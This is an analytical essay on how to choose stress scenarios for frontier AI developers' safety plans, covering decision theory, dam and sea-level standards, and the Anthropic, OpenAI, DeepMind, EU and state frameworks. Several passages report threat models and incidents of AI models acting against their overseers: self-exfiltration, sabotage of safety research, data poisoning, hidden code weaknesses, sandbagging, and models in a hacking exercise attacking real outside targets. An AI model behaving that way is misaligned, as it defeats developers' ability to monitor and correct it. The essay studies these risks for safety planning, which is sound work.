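# How to choose the scenarios that AI developers' safety plans are tested against when probabilities are unreliable

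## Safety plans, test scenarios and deep uncertainty

A safety plan is a public document in which a developer of advanced AI models sets out how it will assess severe risks from those models and what it will do to reduce them. Companies call these documents names such as "framework" or "scaling policy". Much of a plan concerns models that do not exist yet, so the developer will have to keep its promises in conditions that nobody can observe today. By then, rivals may have caught up, and the safeguards may no longer be adequate for the model's abilities. Someone therefore has to decide in which futures the promises must hold. A company will learn little about its plan's weak points if it checks the plan only against the future it expects, but it will probably find that no plan passes if it checks against every disaster that anyone can describe.

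The first safety plans date from September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR counted twelve companies with a published plan by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a plan.

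### Commitments, thresholds and threat models

A safety plan takes effect through its commitments, which are specific promises that often take the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the example of a model that could advise a malicious novice well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The developer would then offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and would store the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could not meet both conditions would neither release the model nor keep it.

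The "if" half of this promise is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the plan calls for stronger safeguards. Developers derive their thresholds from threat models, which METR defines as plausible pathways from an AI system to catastrophic harm. In the weapons example, the pathway is that would-be attackers lack an expert adviser and the AI model fills that role. The commitment depends on this threat model being right, because if attackers actually fail for lack of materials or laboratory skill, the threshold is in the wrong place. A model could then cross it without adding much risk, while another model that helped with the real obstacle went unnoticed. The Carnegie Endowment paper suggests a partial check, in which novices attempt a harmless version of the work with a human expert on call, to see at which steps the expert makes a difference.

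If-then promises appeal to people who disagree about the future. Someone who expects the dangerous ability next year can make one, and so can someone who expects it never, since the sceptic has to do little more than run tests. But the "then" half still depends on a forecast, because safeguards take time to build. The same paper recommends that a company use its own predictions of when the ability will arrive to decide how fast to staff the work. If the ability arrives a year earlier than predicted, the company reaches the threshold with its safeguards unfinished, and safety then depends on whether it actually stops.

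### What a test of a plan consists of

To test a plan against a scenario, an analyst needs the plan, a description of conditions outside the planner's control, a measure of success and a pass mark. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, gives an example from a stylised study of Boston's reservoirs that Brown and colleagues published in 2012. The plan is to leave the reservoirs as they are, and the outside conditions are changes in average annual precipitation and temperature. The measure of success is reliability, the chance of meeting all demand for water in any given year, and the pass mark is 95%. A model of the reservoir system calculates reliability for each combination of precipitation and temperature, and the plan passes if the result is at least 95%.

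The weapons commitment fits the same framework, though less neatly. The outside conditions might include how fast the dangerous ability arrives and how skilled the people trying to steal the weights are. The measure might be the number of days on which the public could use a model with that ability before working safeguards were in place. Someone has to choose the pass mark, which might be zero days or thirty. A stress scenario is one described set of outside conditions. An obvious example is a capability jump, a rise in ability between two assessments that is large compared with the recent trend.

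A stranger candidate comes from Mengesha (2026), *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A model copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how serious the situation is. Mengesha argues that current plans lack explicit triggers for such cases, meaning observable signs, fixed in advance, that set off a change in the plan.

Developers already do a lot of testing, mostly of models. An evaluation measures whether a particular model has reached, or come near, a threshold, which is the "if" in an if-then safety plan. For a weapons threshold, the ideal evaluation would give untrained people the model, give a control group only textbooks and search engines, and count how many in each group managed to build the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use safe proxies or easier question sets and leave a margin for error.

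A plan can fail even when every evaluation is right, because evaluators may spot an ability on the day it appears when the safeguards are still six months from being ready. A test of the plan should also allow for evaluations being wrong. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, a model that seems to lack an ability may show it after different prompting or further training.

### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

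Choosing scenarios would be much easier if planners knew how likely each one was. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight gave the classic account of why they sometimes cannot know. Knight used "risk" for cases in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics, as insurers do. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which no such group exists, because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The first model able to coach someone in making a weapon would be such a case, since there are no earlier cases to count.

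Many later theorists thought the line between risk and uncertainty was unimportant, because they believed a person's willingness to bet reveals a probability for any event, however unusual. In 1961 the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg challenged this view in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* with an example involving two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on the known urn, whether the bet is on red or on black. No probabilities fit both choices, because red and black in the unknown urn would each need a chance below one half, and the two chances must add up to one.

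Ellsberg called information ambiguous when it is so scanty, unreliable or conflicting that people have little confidence in any estimate they draw from it. His evidence was informal. He asked colleagues how they would bet on the urns, and their answers differed. Leonard Savage made choices that violated his own axioms, while Paul Samuelson kept to them. These answers show that thoughtful people do not always act on probabilities, but they don't settle whether people should. Ellsberg expected to find ambiguity in the results of research and development and in "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent", both of which an AI developer has to deal with when planning for misuse of its future models.

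The urns are still a tidy problem. Everyone knows which colours are possible, how the draw works and what the prize is worth. Planners use a further term, deep uncertainty, for situations in which even that much is in dispute, and they usually cite a 2003 book for it, Lempert, Popper and Bankes's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. By the definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a web page from the American policy institute where much of this work began, deep uncertainty exists when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

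- the model that describes how the main forces in the system are related
- the probabilities of the key variables
- the way to weigh and value the possible outcomes

AI safety plans plausibly meet all three conditions. People dispute how an ability turns into harm, how likely the harm is, and how long it is worth delaying a useful technology to avoid a small chance of catastrophe.

### Starting from the plan

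Planners have traditionally predicted first and then acted. Robert Lempert, one of the book's three authors, describes this method as three questions asked in order: what will conditions be, what is the best decision for those conditions, and how sensitive is that decision to errors in the forecast? The method works well when the forecast is good. Most forecasters for the rail tunnel under the English Channel left out cheap airlines and price cuts by the ferries. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted.

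Lempert's alternative starts with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. The analyst looks for conditions that break the plan, revises it and tries again. The Boston study follows this pattern. Brown and colleagues first worked out which climates would be too dry for the existing system. They then only needed to ask climate scientists how likely those climates were. A forecast-first study would have begun with detailed projections of the regional climate, which are expensive and uncertain, and which may be most accurate on variables that hardly matter to a reservoir.

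Helgeson openly acknowledges the drawbacks. The label "too dry" covers both a system that is 90% reliable and one that is 30% reliable, though the two would be very different to live with. The line also applies to only one plan, since a larger reservoir would fail under different conditions, and decision theorists tend to distrust any framing of a choice that favours one option from the start. The usual reply is to repeat the exercise with each serious alternative as the starting point.

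Mengesha applies the same criticism of forecasting to AI, arguing that developers and regulators who must first agree on a forecast will either deadlock over its assumptions or settle on one and be unprepared when events diverge from it. The argument relies on comparisons with fields such as nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, so it is a reason to try the method on safety plans but doesn't prove that it will work there.

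Analysts who start from the plan also judge it by its robustness, meaning how well it performs across many plausible futures, whereas a forecaster would look for the best plan for the one expected future. To compare plans, analysts use a robustness metric, a formula that turns a plan's results across all the scenarios into one number, and their choice of formula affects the comparison.

Suppose that under plan A the public is exposed to an unprotected model for zero days in nine futures out of ten and for 60 days in the tenth, while under plan B the exposure is 10 days in every future. Plan B has the better worst case (10 days against 60), but plan A has the better average (6 days against 10). If the measure is the share of futures in which a plan keeps exposure within a set limit, the ranking depends on that limit, with plan B ahead at 14 days and plan A ahead at 7.

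### Kinds of scenario

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, use a common division of scenarios into three types. Predictive scenarios describe what is likely to happen, such as the most probable year in which a model crosses the weapons threshold. Explorative scenarios describe what could happen, such as the ability arriving in half the expected time. Normative scenarios start from an outcome and work back to the conditions that would produce it. Despite the name, the outcome need not be one that anybody wants. McPhail and colleagues count the search for conditions in which a plan fails as normative. An AI developer would be writing a normative scenario if it asked what would have to go wrong for a dangerous model to be on sale without safeguards.

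The number of scenarios varies even more than the type. Planners who want coherent stories about alternative futures usually write about three to nine, often in workshops with the people the decision will affect. Planners who want to cover a broad range of combined changes have a computer generate between 100 and 15,000, with little outside input. Each scenario in these large sets is a list of numbers, one for each uncertain condition, and can only be used as input to a simulation. A written scenario needs no simulation and can include things that nobody knows how to quantify, like a government's reaction to an accident. But a handful of stories leaves most combinations of conditions unexamined, and which ones are left out depends on what the writers consider plausible.

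Most of the worked examples come from water planning, which shares with AI development a lack of good forecasts, decisions that are hard to reverse, and uncertain thresholds. A reservoir's builders must live with their decisions for decades, and a developer that publishes a model's weights can never take them back. In the Lake Problem, a standard test case, a town decides how much pollution to let into its lake in each of the next 100 years. Controlling pollution costs money, but too much phosphorus tips the lake into a worse state, and the town does not know exactly where that critical level lies. McPhail and colleagues regard uncertain thresholds and conflicts between economic and environmental goals as typical of real water decisions. Developers face a similar problem when they weigh the value of a release against a danger level they cannot locate precisely.

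The comparison has limits because attackers and competitors, unlike rainfall, respond to the plans a developer makes. Water planners also have simulations that they trust.

Planners have developed three ways to decide which futures to test a plan against. They can use the worst credible case, which is the most severe scenario they accept as possible and agree to prepare for. They can give every scenario a probability and judge the plan by its average result, weighted by those probabilities. Or they can use a vulnerability search, in which analysts run the plan through many simulated futures and identify the conditions in which it fails.

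## How current safety plans and laws select scenarios

The safety plans and laws of late 2026 cover kinds of harm in detail but future conditions only briefly. A developer normally chooses threat models, such as a novice using an AI model to make a weapon, and then checks whether its models could contribute to that harm. Most of the documents leave open whether the developer's promises would hold if AI abilities arrived earlier than expected, or if a rival released a similar model without safeguards.

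### Anthropic's criteria

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Under this policy the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must state the criteria for deciding which threat models to assess. The policy sets no criteria of its own. It does fix a minimum list of four threat models, so the criteria can lengthen the list but not shorten it:

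- People with basic technical training use AI to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
- A well-resourced team uses AI in place of the scarce experts it would need to design new ones.
- An AI system with extensive access to sensitive assets carries out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely.
- AI automates research and development, above all in AI itself, and progress becomes dangerously fast.

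The criteria appear in an appendix to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). The leading one is a combination of high potential damages and high likelihood, which Anthropic relates to the idea of expected damages. To calculate these, an analyst multiplies the size of each potential harm by its probability and adds up the results. If p is the probability of a harm and d its size, then:

expected damages = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

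Anthropic says it sometimes makes rough estimates of this sum and otherwise reasons informally about which threats would score highly.

One of Anthropic's rough estimates concerns sabotage. The company gives priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%. It infers that the expected harm from sabotage is about half as large as the expected harm from the catastrophes themselves. This comparison works whether the starting figure is 2% or 20%, but it assumes that the sabotage takes place. Multiplying by the probability of sabotage would lower the estimate.

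*Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, sets out the probabilities Anthropic had assigned by August to the threat from new biological weapons. The company gave each threat actor a 1% to 10% chance of attempting such a weapon, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a finished weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single actor. Anthropic's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, ten times higher at both ends, as they would be with ten such actors. The highest overall estimate is 400 times the lowest, so any expected damages calculated from them would differ by the same factor. thezvi thinks several of the inputs are too low, particularly the chance of accidental release.

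Anthropic also requires that AI have a clear role in creating risk beyond what other technologies already create. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or not very damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change that pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether there would be early warning of a threat. If warning is unlikely, it sees more reason to concentrate on prevention.

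The comparison with history is hard to make under deep uncertainty, because the most worrying abilities have no historical record. The exception for specific reasons helps, and sabotage by AI models made the list with no real precedent. But someone has to be able to give the reason in advance, so the list will tend to omit threats that nobody has thought through. Anthropic's reason for keeping the list short is that it expects close work on a few risks to produce sturdier safeguards than thin work on many, and some of those safeguards to carry over to other risks.

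### The ratings in February and August

For each threat model, Anthropic rates the risk that remains after its safeguards. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the models it had in mid-July, including Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. No rating went above "low", but most got worse.

| Threat model | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by misaligned AI | Very low but not negligible | Low |
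| Automated research and development | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (later revised to low) | Low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic revised the February rating for known weapons after discovering that it had run 133 million contractor exchanges without its bioweapon filters (described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). thezvi points out that the labels have no strict definitions. In the reservoir example's terms, there is a measure of success but no agreed pass mark.

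The sabotage rating rose in two steps. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk from Mythos Preview at very low, though higher than for earlier models. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models, giving them internet access and removing their normal safeguards. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets outside the exercise. A security blogger's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic wrote that its formal argument probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating anyway. That seems a sensible response to surprising evidence, but it means the rating did not come from Anthropic's published method.

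Automated research is harder to rate because the tests are saturated, meaning models score so close to the top that a better model can no longer get a noticeably better result. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a passage on Model 2 in which Anthropic said it was less confident than before because its most concrete task-based evaluations "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

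In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling out that a model had reached its research threshold was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because most of the relevant evaluations were saturated. METR agreed with the rating but considered the evidence for it inadequate.

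For the August report, Anthropic used a newer test that measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems Anthropic staff had once solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%. By that estimate, the threshold was still about 22 points away in July, but another gain as large as the 12.5 points between those two models would cover more than half of that distance.

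### What the research threshold leaves out

The wording of this threshold also determines which futures count. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other way to cross it is through "dramatic acceleration", which means roughly that AI progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automated research, and looks set to speed up further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if extra computing power and better algorithms had together been improving models by a factor of 9 each year, the new yearly factor would be about 81.

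In July Anthropic settled a difficult case, in which AI tools greatly speed up research while something else, such as a shortage of chips, slows it down, so the overall pace of progress stays the same. Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend might simply continue. That forecast is reasonable, but it doesn't cover what happens if the shortage ends. The hidden acceleration would then show up all at once, so a test of the plan should probably include that case.

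In the far more extreme version of the threat that Anthropic considers most relevant to decisions, automated research speeds up further research and multiplies effective scale by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. Anthropic treats the doubling threshold as an early warning of this. According to thezvi, the safeguards planned for the threshold deal mainly with theft and internal misuse, and don't address rapid technological change or the concentration of power, although Anthropic names both as dangers. Anthropic hasn't shown that its plan would cope with this scenario.

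### Eight pathways to sabotage

The August report breaks the sabotage threat into eight pathways. A model might do deliberately poor safety research, or undermine particular projects. It might hide weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, or poison those models' training data. It might copy itself out of the company, or run undetected inside it. It might also interfere with research at other AI developers, or with decisions in major governments.

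Anthropic divides the total risk into harm through these eight pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose. It argues that the last two risks are low. A LessWrong post, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, finds the argument about other pathways unsatisfying because it amounts to Anthropic having thought as hard as it could and come up with these eight.

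thezvi makes a sharper objection. If a developer lists eight dangers and then prepares for those eight, its success against them reveals little about how it would do against a ninth. The list would be better evidence if the people designing the safeguards had never seen it, in the way that researchers hold back some data to test a model they have trained on the rest. For anyone choosing stress scenarios this is a strong point, and it applies to every plan that uses one list both to design safeguards and to judge them.

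The scope of the threat also seems to have narrowed. The February report included innocent mistakes by AI models in high-stakes settings among the possible causes of harm. A model that wrecks a safety experiment by accident can do as much damage as one that does so deliberately, but according to thezvi, Anthropic excluded honest mistakes and sloppy code in August.

### The argument over cyber risk

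Cyberattacks are not among the four threat models, so they have no rating or threshold in Anthropic's policy. But the security blogger considers offensive hacking the biggest reason for the changes in the August report. The incidents that raised the sabotage rating were cyberattacks, and Anthropic counts hacking ability among the high-risk skills it tries to stop rivals from copying.

One argument for leaving cyber out is that many attacks happen every year without global catastrophe, so the threat does badly on Anthropic's historical comparison. thezvi accepts that hacking may not be catastrophic enough on its own, but finds the omission odd and thinks the company has to deal with the threat in practice. Anthropic has done so by holding Mythos Preview back from general release for an extended period and setting up Project Glasswing, an effort to secure critical software.

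So Anthropic acted despite the omission, but analysts can test a commitment only if it exists beforehand. An analyst asking what Anthropic would do if hacking ability doubled in three months would find no threshold in the policy and would have to guess from the company's past behaviour.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

One part of Anthropic's policy, Appendix A, does describe outside conditions. It sets out three situations in the race between developers and attaches a commitment to each. Two of them depend on "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated research threshold.

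In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and release until it either has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make a strong argument that it has contained this risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary. In the third, a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay.

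This leaves out the case in which Anthropic and a careless rival reach the threshold together. Anthropic makes no commitment to delay in that case, although that case was why it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. If it relies heavily on a comparison with rivals' risks to justify going ahead, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve.

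The standards of evidence matter as much as the situations. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and then no commitment takes effect. Suppose it is six months ahead of everyone but cannot prove it because rivals keep their best models in-house. The appendix would not require a delay, even though little would be lost by delaying.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

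Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible causal path from the AI's ability to the harm, and evaluators must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three categories that qualified were biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

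Several of OpenAI's criteria resemble Anthropic's. Both companies look for threats to which AI adds something that other technologies do not, and both give weight to harms that leave no time to respond. On likelihood, OpenAI requires only that a path to harm be plausible, while Anthropic prefers threats that combine likelihood with damage.

They differ more seriously on measurement. Anthropic treats a lack of early warning as a reason to give a threat more attention, whereas OpenAI will not track a category that it cannot measure. It puts such categories on a separate research list, which in 2025 included sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests). OpenAI's rule keeps its commitments enforceable, because a threshold that nobody can measure will never trigger anything. But the rule can also keep a threat off the main list because it is hard to detect, even though that difficulty makes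 it more dangerous. The saturation of Anthropic's research evaluations also suggests that a category that is measurable when it joins the list may not stay measurable.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff identify the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum set of abilities it would need for each. The company uses that set as a threshold, called a critical capability level. McPhail and colleagues would class this as a normative scenario, but its conditions are all properties of the model and do not include the state of the company's safeguards or its rivals' behaviour. That version covered weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and included an exploratory approach to misalignment.

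The other two companies therefore both list cyber risk. In August 2026, Axios reported, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Anthropic had made a similar decision about Mythos Preview without a threshold, but outsiders can check OpenAI's decision against a published rule.

OpenAI may also relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI confirms the change, announces it publicly and judges that its adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. This provision addresses the careless rival that Anthropic's appendix omits, but it permits weaker safeguards in response.

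### The EU Code of Practice

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such company plans as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, broadly those large enough to affect society as a whole. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that providers can follow to show compliance. Its Safety and Security chapter is the only one of these documents that explicitly calls for scenarios.

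Under the chapter, a provider starts by listing risks. Measure 2.1 requires it to use a structured process to find risks specific to its model, and to include four that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Because those four are mandatory, a company can't use its own criteria, such as expected damages or historical precedent, to leave cyber offence off the list.

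Measure 2.2 then requires "appropriate" scenarios for each risk on the list, in an appropriate number and level of detail. It gives no rule for selecting them. A provider could write one paragraph on the most likely attack or fifty pages on the worst, and could defend either as appropriate. The measure also doesn't require a scenario in which the provider's own safeguards are put in place late.

The provider uses the scenarios in the next two steps. Under Measure 3.3, it builds on them to model how the risk could lead to harm, using methods that are at least state of the art. Under Measure 3.4, it estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a number, but it can also be a label such as "moderate" or a cell in a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high impact". Anthropic's verbal ratings would fit this format. The Code therefore requires probability estimates but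 allows them to be so imprecise that two providers with very different beliefs could submit the same answer.

Measure 4.1 governs whether the provider may go ahead. The provider must define measurable tiers of risk, based at least on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin to account for the limits of its evaluations and safeguards and for possible changes in them. This margin is the closest the Code comes to requiring robustness, but the provider decides how wide to make it. The natural way to decide would be to consider how badly things could go in the scenarios from Measure 2.2, so a provider that wrote mild scenarios could justify a thin margin.

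Measure 1.1 of the Code requires a provider to estimate when it expects to have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached. The provider can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use forecasts pooled with other providers, but must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. These estimates are useful for designing stress tests. If a company expects to reach a tier in 18 to 30 months and needs 12 months to build the safeguards, anyone can ask what would happen if the model arrived in nine months, but the Code doesn't require the company to consider that scenario.

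### California and New York

California's SB 53 selects scenarios mainly through its definition of catastrophic risk. The law covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

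The law requires the plan to explain how the developer sets thresholds for these risks, applies safeguards and reviews their adequacy before release. The plan must also cover risks from the developer's own internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law does not require particular scenarios, a set number of them or an estimate of probability beyond the standard "foreseeable and material". Because the harm must come from one incident, a developer could leave out damage that builds up over many small ones.

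Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* and covers the statutory definition in separate compliance documents, so it works with two lists of risks. For example, a cyberattack that a model carries out on its own meets the statutory definition but is not one of the policy's four core threat models.

New York's RAISE Act also leaves the choice of scenarios to developers. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to have written procedures for testing whether a model posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to resemble California's law, effective January 2027.

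### The method implicit in each document

No company or legislature describes its approach as worst-case, probability-weighted or failure-seeking, so any classification has to be based on what the rules reward. Anthropic's documents are the most mixed. The company picks threat models largely by expected damages, but its policy also contains industry-wide recommendations that read like worst credible cases. For example, past the research threshold, a developer should be able to withstand the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime, as well as malicious insiders, including its own chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Its current security standard does not cover sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company.

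| Document | What decides which scenarios count | Implicit method |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy and Risk Reports | Expected damages, historical comparison and early warning; severe cases in the industry recommendations | Mixed, mainly probability-weighted |
| OpenAI's framework | A plausible, measurable path to severe and irreversible harm | Worst-case, limited to what evaluators can measure |
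| Google DeepMind's framework | Foreseeable paths to severe harm, traced back to abilities | Worst-case |
| EU Code of Practice | Four fixed risks and any others found; "appropriate" scenarios; estimates of probability and severity | Mixed |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A legal minimum of harm and, in California, listed types of incident | Worst-case in the definition, otherwise open |

None of the documents is failure-seeking. Developers do pay outsiders to find prompts that defeat their filters, and in early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several. But these exercises each test one safeguard under present conditions. No rule requires a developer to test its plan against different assumptions about the speed of progress, the conduct of rivals or the reliability of its evaluations.

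## The case for testing against the worst credible case

Planners test against the worst credible case because some losses are permanent. An insurer can recover from a bad year over the next ten, so it can sensibly judge its policies by their average result. If a developer's model helps someone start a pandemic, neither the developer nor the victims will have that chance to recover.

Calculating an average also requires probabilities, and Anthropic's own estimates for new biological weapons span a factor of 400. People who disagree that widely about how likely a disaster is may still agree that it could happen, which is all the agreement a worst-case test requires. A developer that prepares for a disaster that never comes has wasted money and perhaps some months, while one that fails to prepare for a disaster that does come may be unable to repair the damage. On this view, a safety plan should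 have to survive the worst future that anyone can credibly describe, even if nobody can agree on its probability.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Decision theorists have two formal versions of this idea, and *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) sets out both in the same notation. Let x₁, x₂, … be the available plans and s₁, s₂, … the scenarios. Then f(xᵢ, sⱼ) is the performance of plan xᵢ in scenario sⱼ, with higher numbers better.

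Maximin, which McPhail and colleagues trace to Abraham Wald's work of 1950, gives each plan a score R equal to its worst result in any scenario:

R(xᵢ) = minⱼ f(xᵢ, sⱼ)

The planner chooses the plan with the highest score. Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each plan with the best one available. The regret r of a plan in a scenario is the amount by which it falls short of the plan that does best there:

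r(xᵢ, sⱼ) = maxₖ f(xₖ, sⱼ) − f(xᵢ, sⱼ)

The first term on the right is the best result that any available plan xₖ achieves in scenario sⱼ. The planner finds each plan's largest regret across all the scenarios, then chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

The two rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a developer must either release a model with strong hacking skills or hold it back. In a quiet future, attackers make little use of such models. In a hostile one, they use them heavily, and a rival releases a similar model anyway. The table gives hypothetical losses in billions of dollars (performance is the negative of the loss).

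| Plan | Loss in the quiet future | Loss in the hostile future | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Release | 0 | 45 | 45 | 5 |

Maximin favours holding back, because a loss of 40 is better than a loss of 45. Minimax regret favours release. Releasing is only 5 worse than holding back in the hostile future, because most of the damage there happens whatever the developer does, but holding back is 10 worse in the quiet future. Maximin therefore suits a planner who must stay above some floor in every future, and minimax regret suits one who wants to avoid making a much worse choice than necessary. Each rule scores a plan on only one extreme scenario, which McPhail and colleagues regard as highly risk-averse.

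### The largest possible rainfall

American engineers have used a worst credible case for more than 75 years. They design high-hazard dams and nuclear power plants to withstand the flood from the "probable maximum precipitation", officially defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible at a given place, over a given area and length of time. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) explains how hydrologists estimate this depth.

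They start with a catalogue of extreme storms, some of which people measured with whatever happened to be standing outside. A mason jar supplied the figure for Smethport, Pennsylvania, where 780 mm fell in four and a half hours in July 1942. The hydrologists decide which of these storms could have happened over the dam's catchment, a step called transposition. They then scale up each storm to the rain it might have dropped in the dampest possible air, and correct for mountainous terrain. For a single storm the calculation is roughly:

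adjusted rainfall = P × (Wₘ ÷ W) × (B ÷ A)

Here P is the rain that fell, W is the water vapour in the air during the storm, and Wₘ is the most that the air at that location could contain. A and B are the rainfall depths expected once in a long period, often 100 years, at the storm's original site and at the dam. For example, a storm might have dropped 500 mm of rain from air containing 50 mm of water, when the air there could have contained at most 65 mm. If the 100-year rainfall is 10% lower at the dam, the result is 500 × 1.3 × 0.9, or 585 mm. The estimate is essentially the largest such figure from any eligible storm.

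Transposition usually affects the estimate most, and it relies on expert opinion. Estimates for much of the eastern United States depend on how far from Smethport the 1942 storm could have occurred. The National Academies' committee also found that the moisture step lacks a solid scientific foundation, that the standard methods don't account for climate change, and that nobody has made a compelling case that rainfall has an upper limit. Real storms have exceeded some of the estimates.

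The committee therefore recommended a new definition, under which the probable maximum is a depth "with an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period. Rough calculations put the annual chance of exceeding today's estimates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. If the chance were 1 in 10,000 for all of the country's more than 16,000 high-hazard dams, the committee would expect about two catastrophic failures a year, which it thought the public would probably not accept. At 1 in 10 million, the same arithmetic gives one failure in roughly 600 years. Because "maximum" had been used for both standards, nobody had to state which one a dam met.

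Still, the old method has worked in practice. According to the National Academies, failures caused by floods beyond the design standard are exceedingly rare. A rule can be wrong about the physics and still produce dams that are big enough. But engineers have learned that this rule does so only by watching thousands of dams for decades. AI safety plans have no comparable record, since the first ones date from 2023.

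### Extreme sea levels

Coastal planners in England use a worst credible case more sparingly. Under the government's planning guidance, *Flood risk assessments*, they normally use sea-level allowances set at the 70th and 95th percentiles of the projections. In the south-east, the higher allowance is about 1.15 m by 2100. For power stations, harbours and other major projects, planners may also have to consider a "credible maximum scenario", called H++, with a rise of 1.9 m.

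Under the guidance, H++ is a sensitivity test, meant to ensure that the builders could adapt the project later, for example by leaving enough space to improve the flood defences. They don't have to defend against 1.9 m from the start. This approach seems a better model for safety plans than dam design. A regulator could ask a developer to show that it could tighten its security within three months if a rival's model turned out to be far ahead of expectations, without requiring it to pay for that security today.

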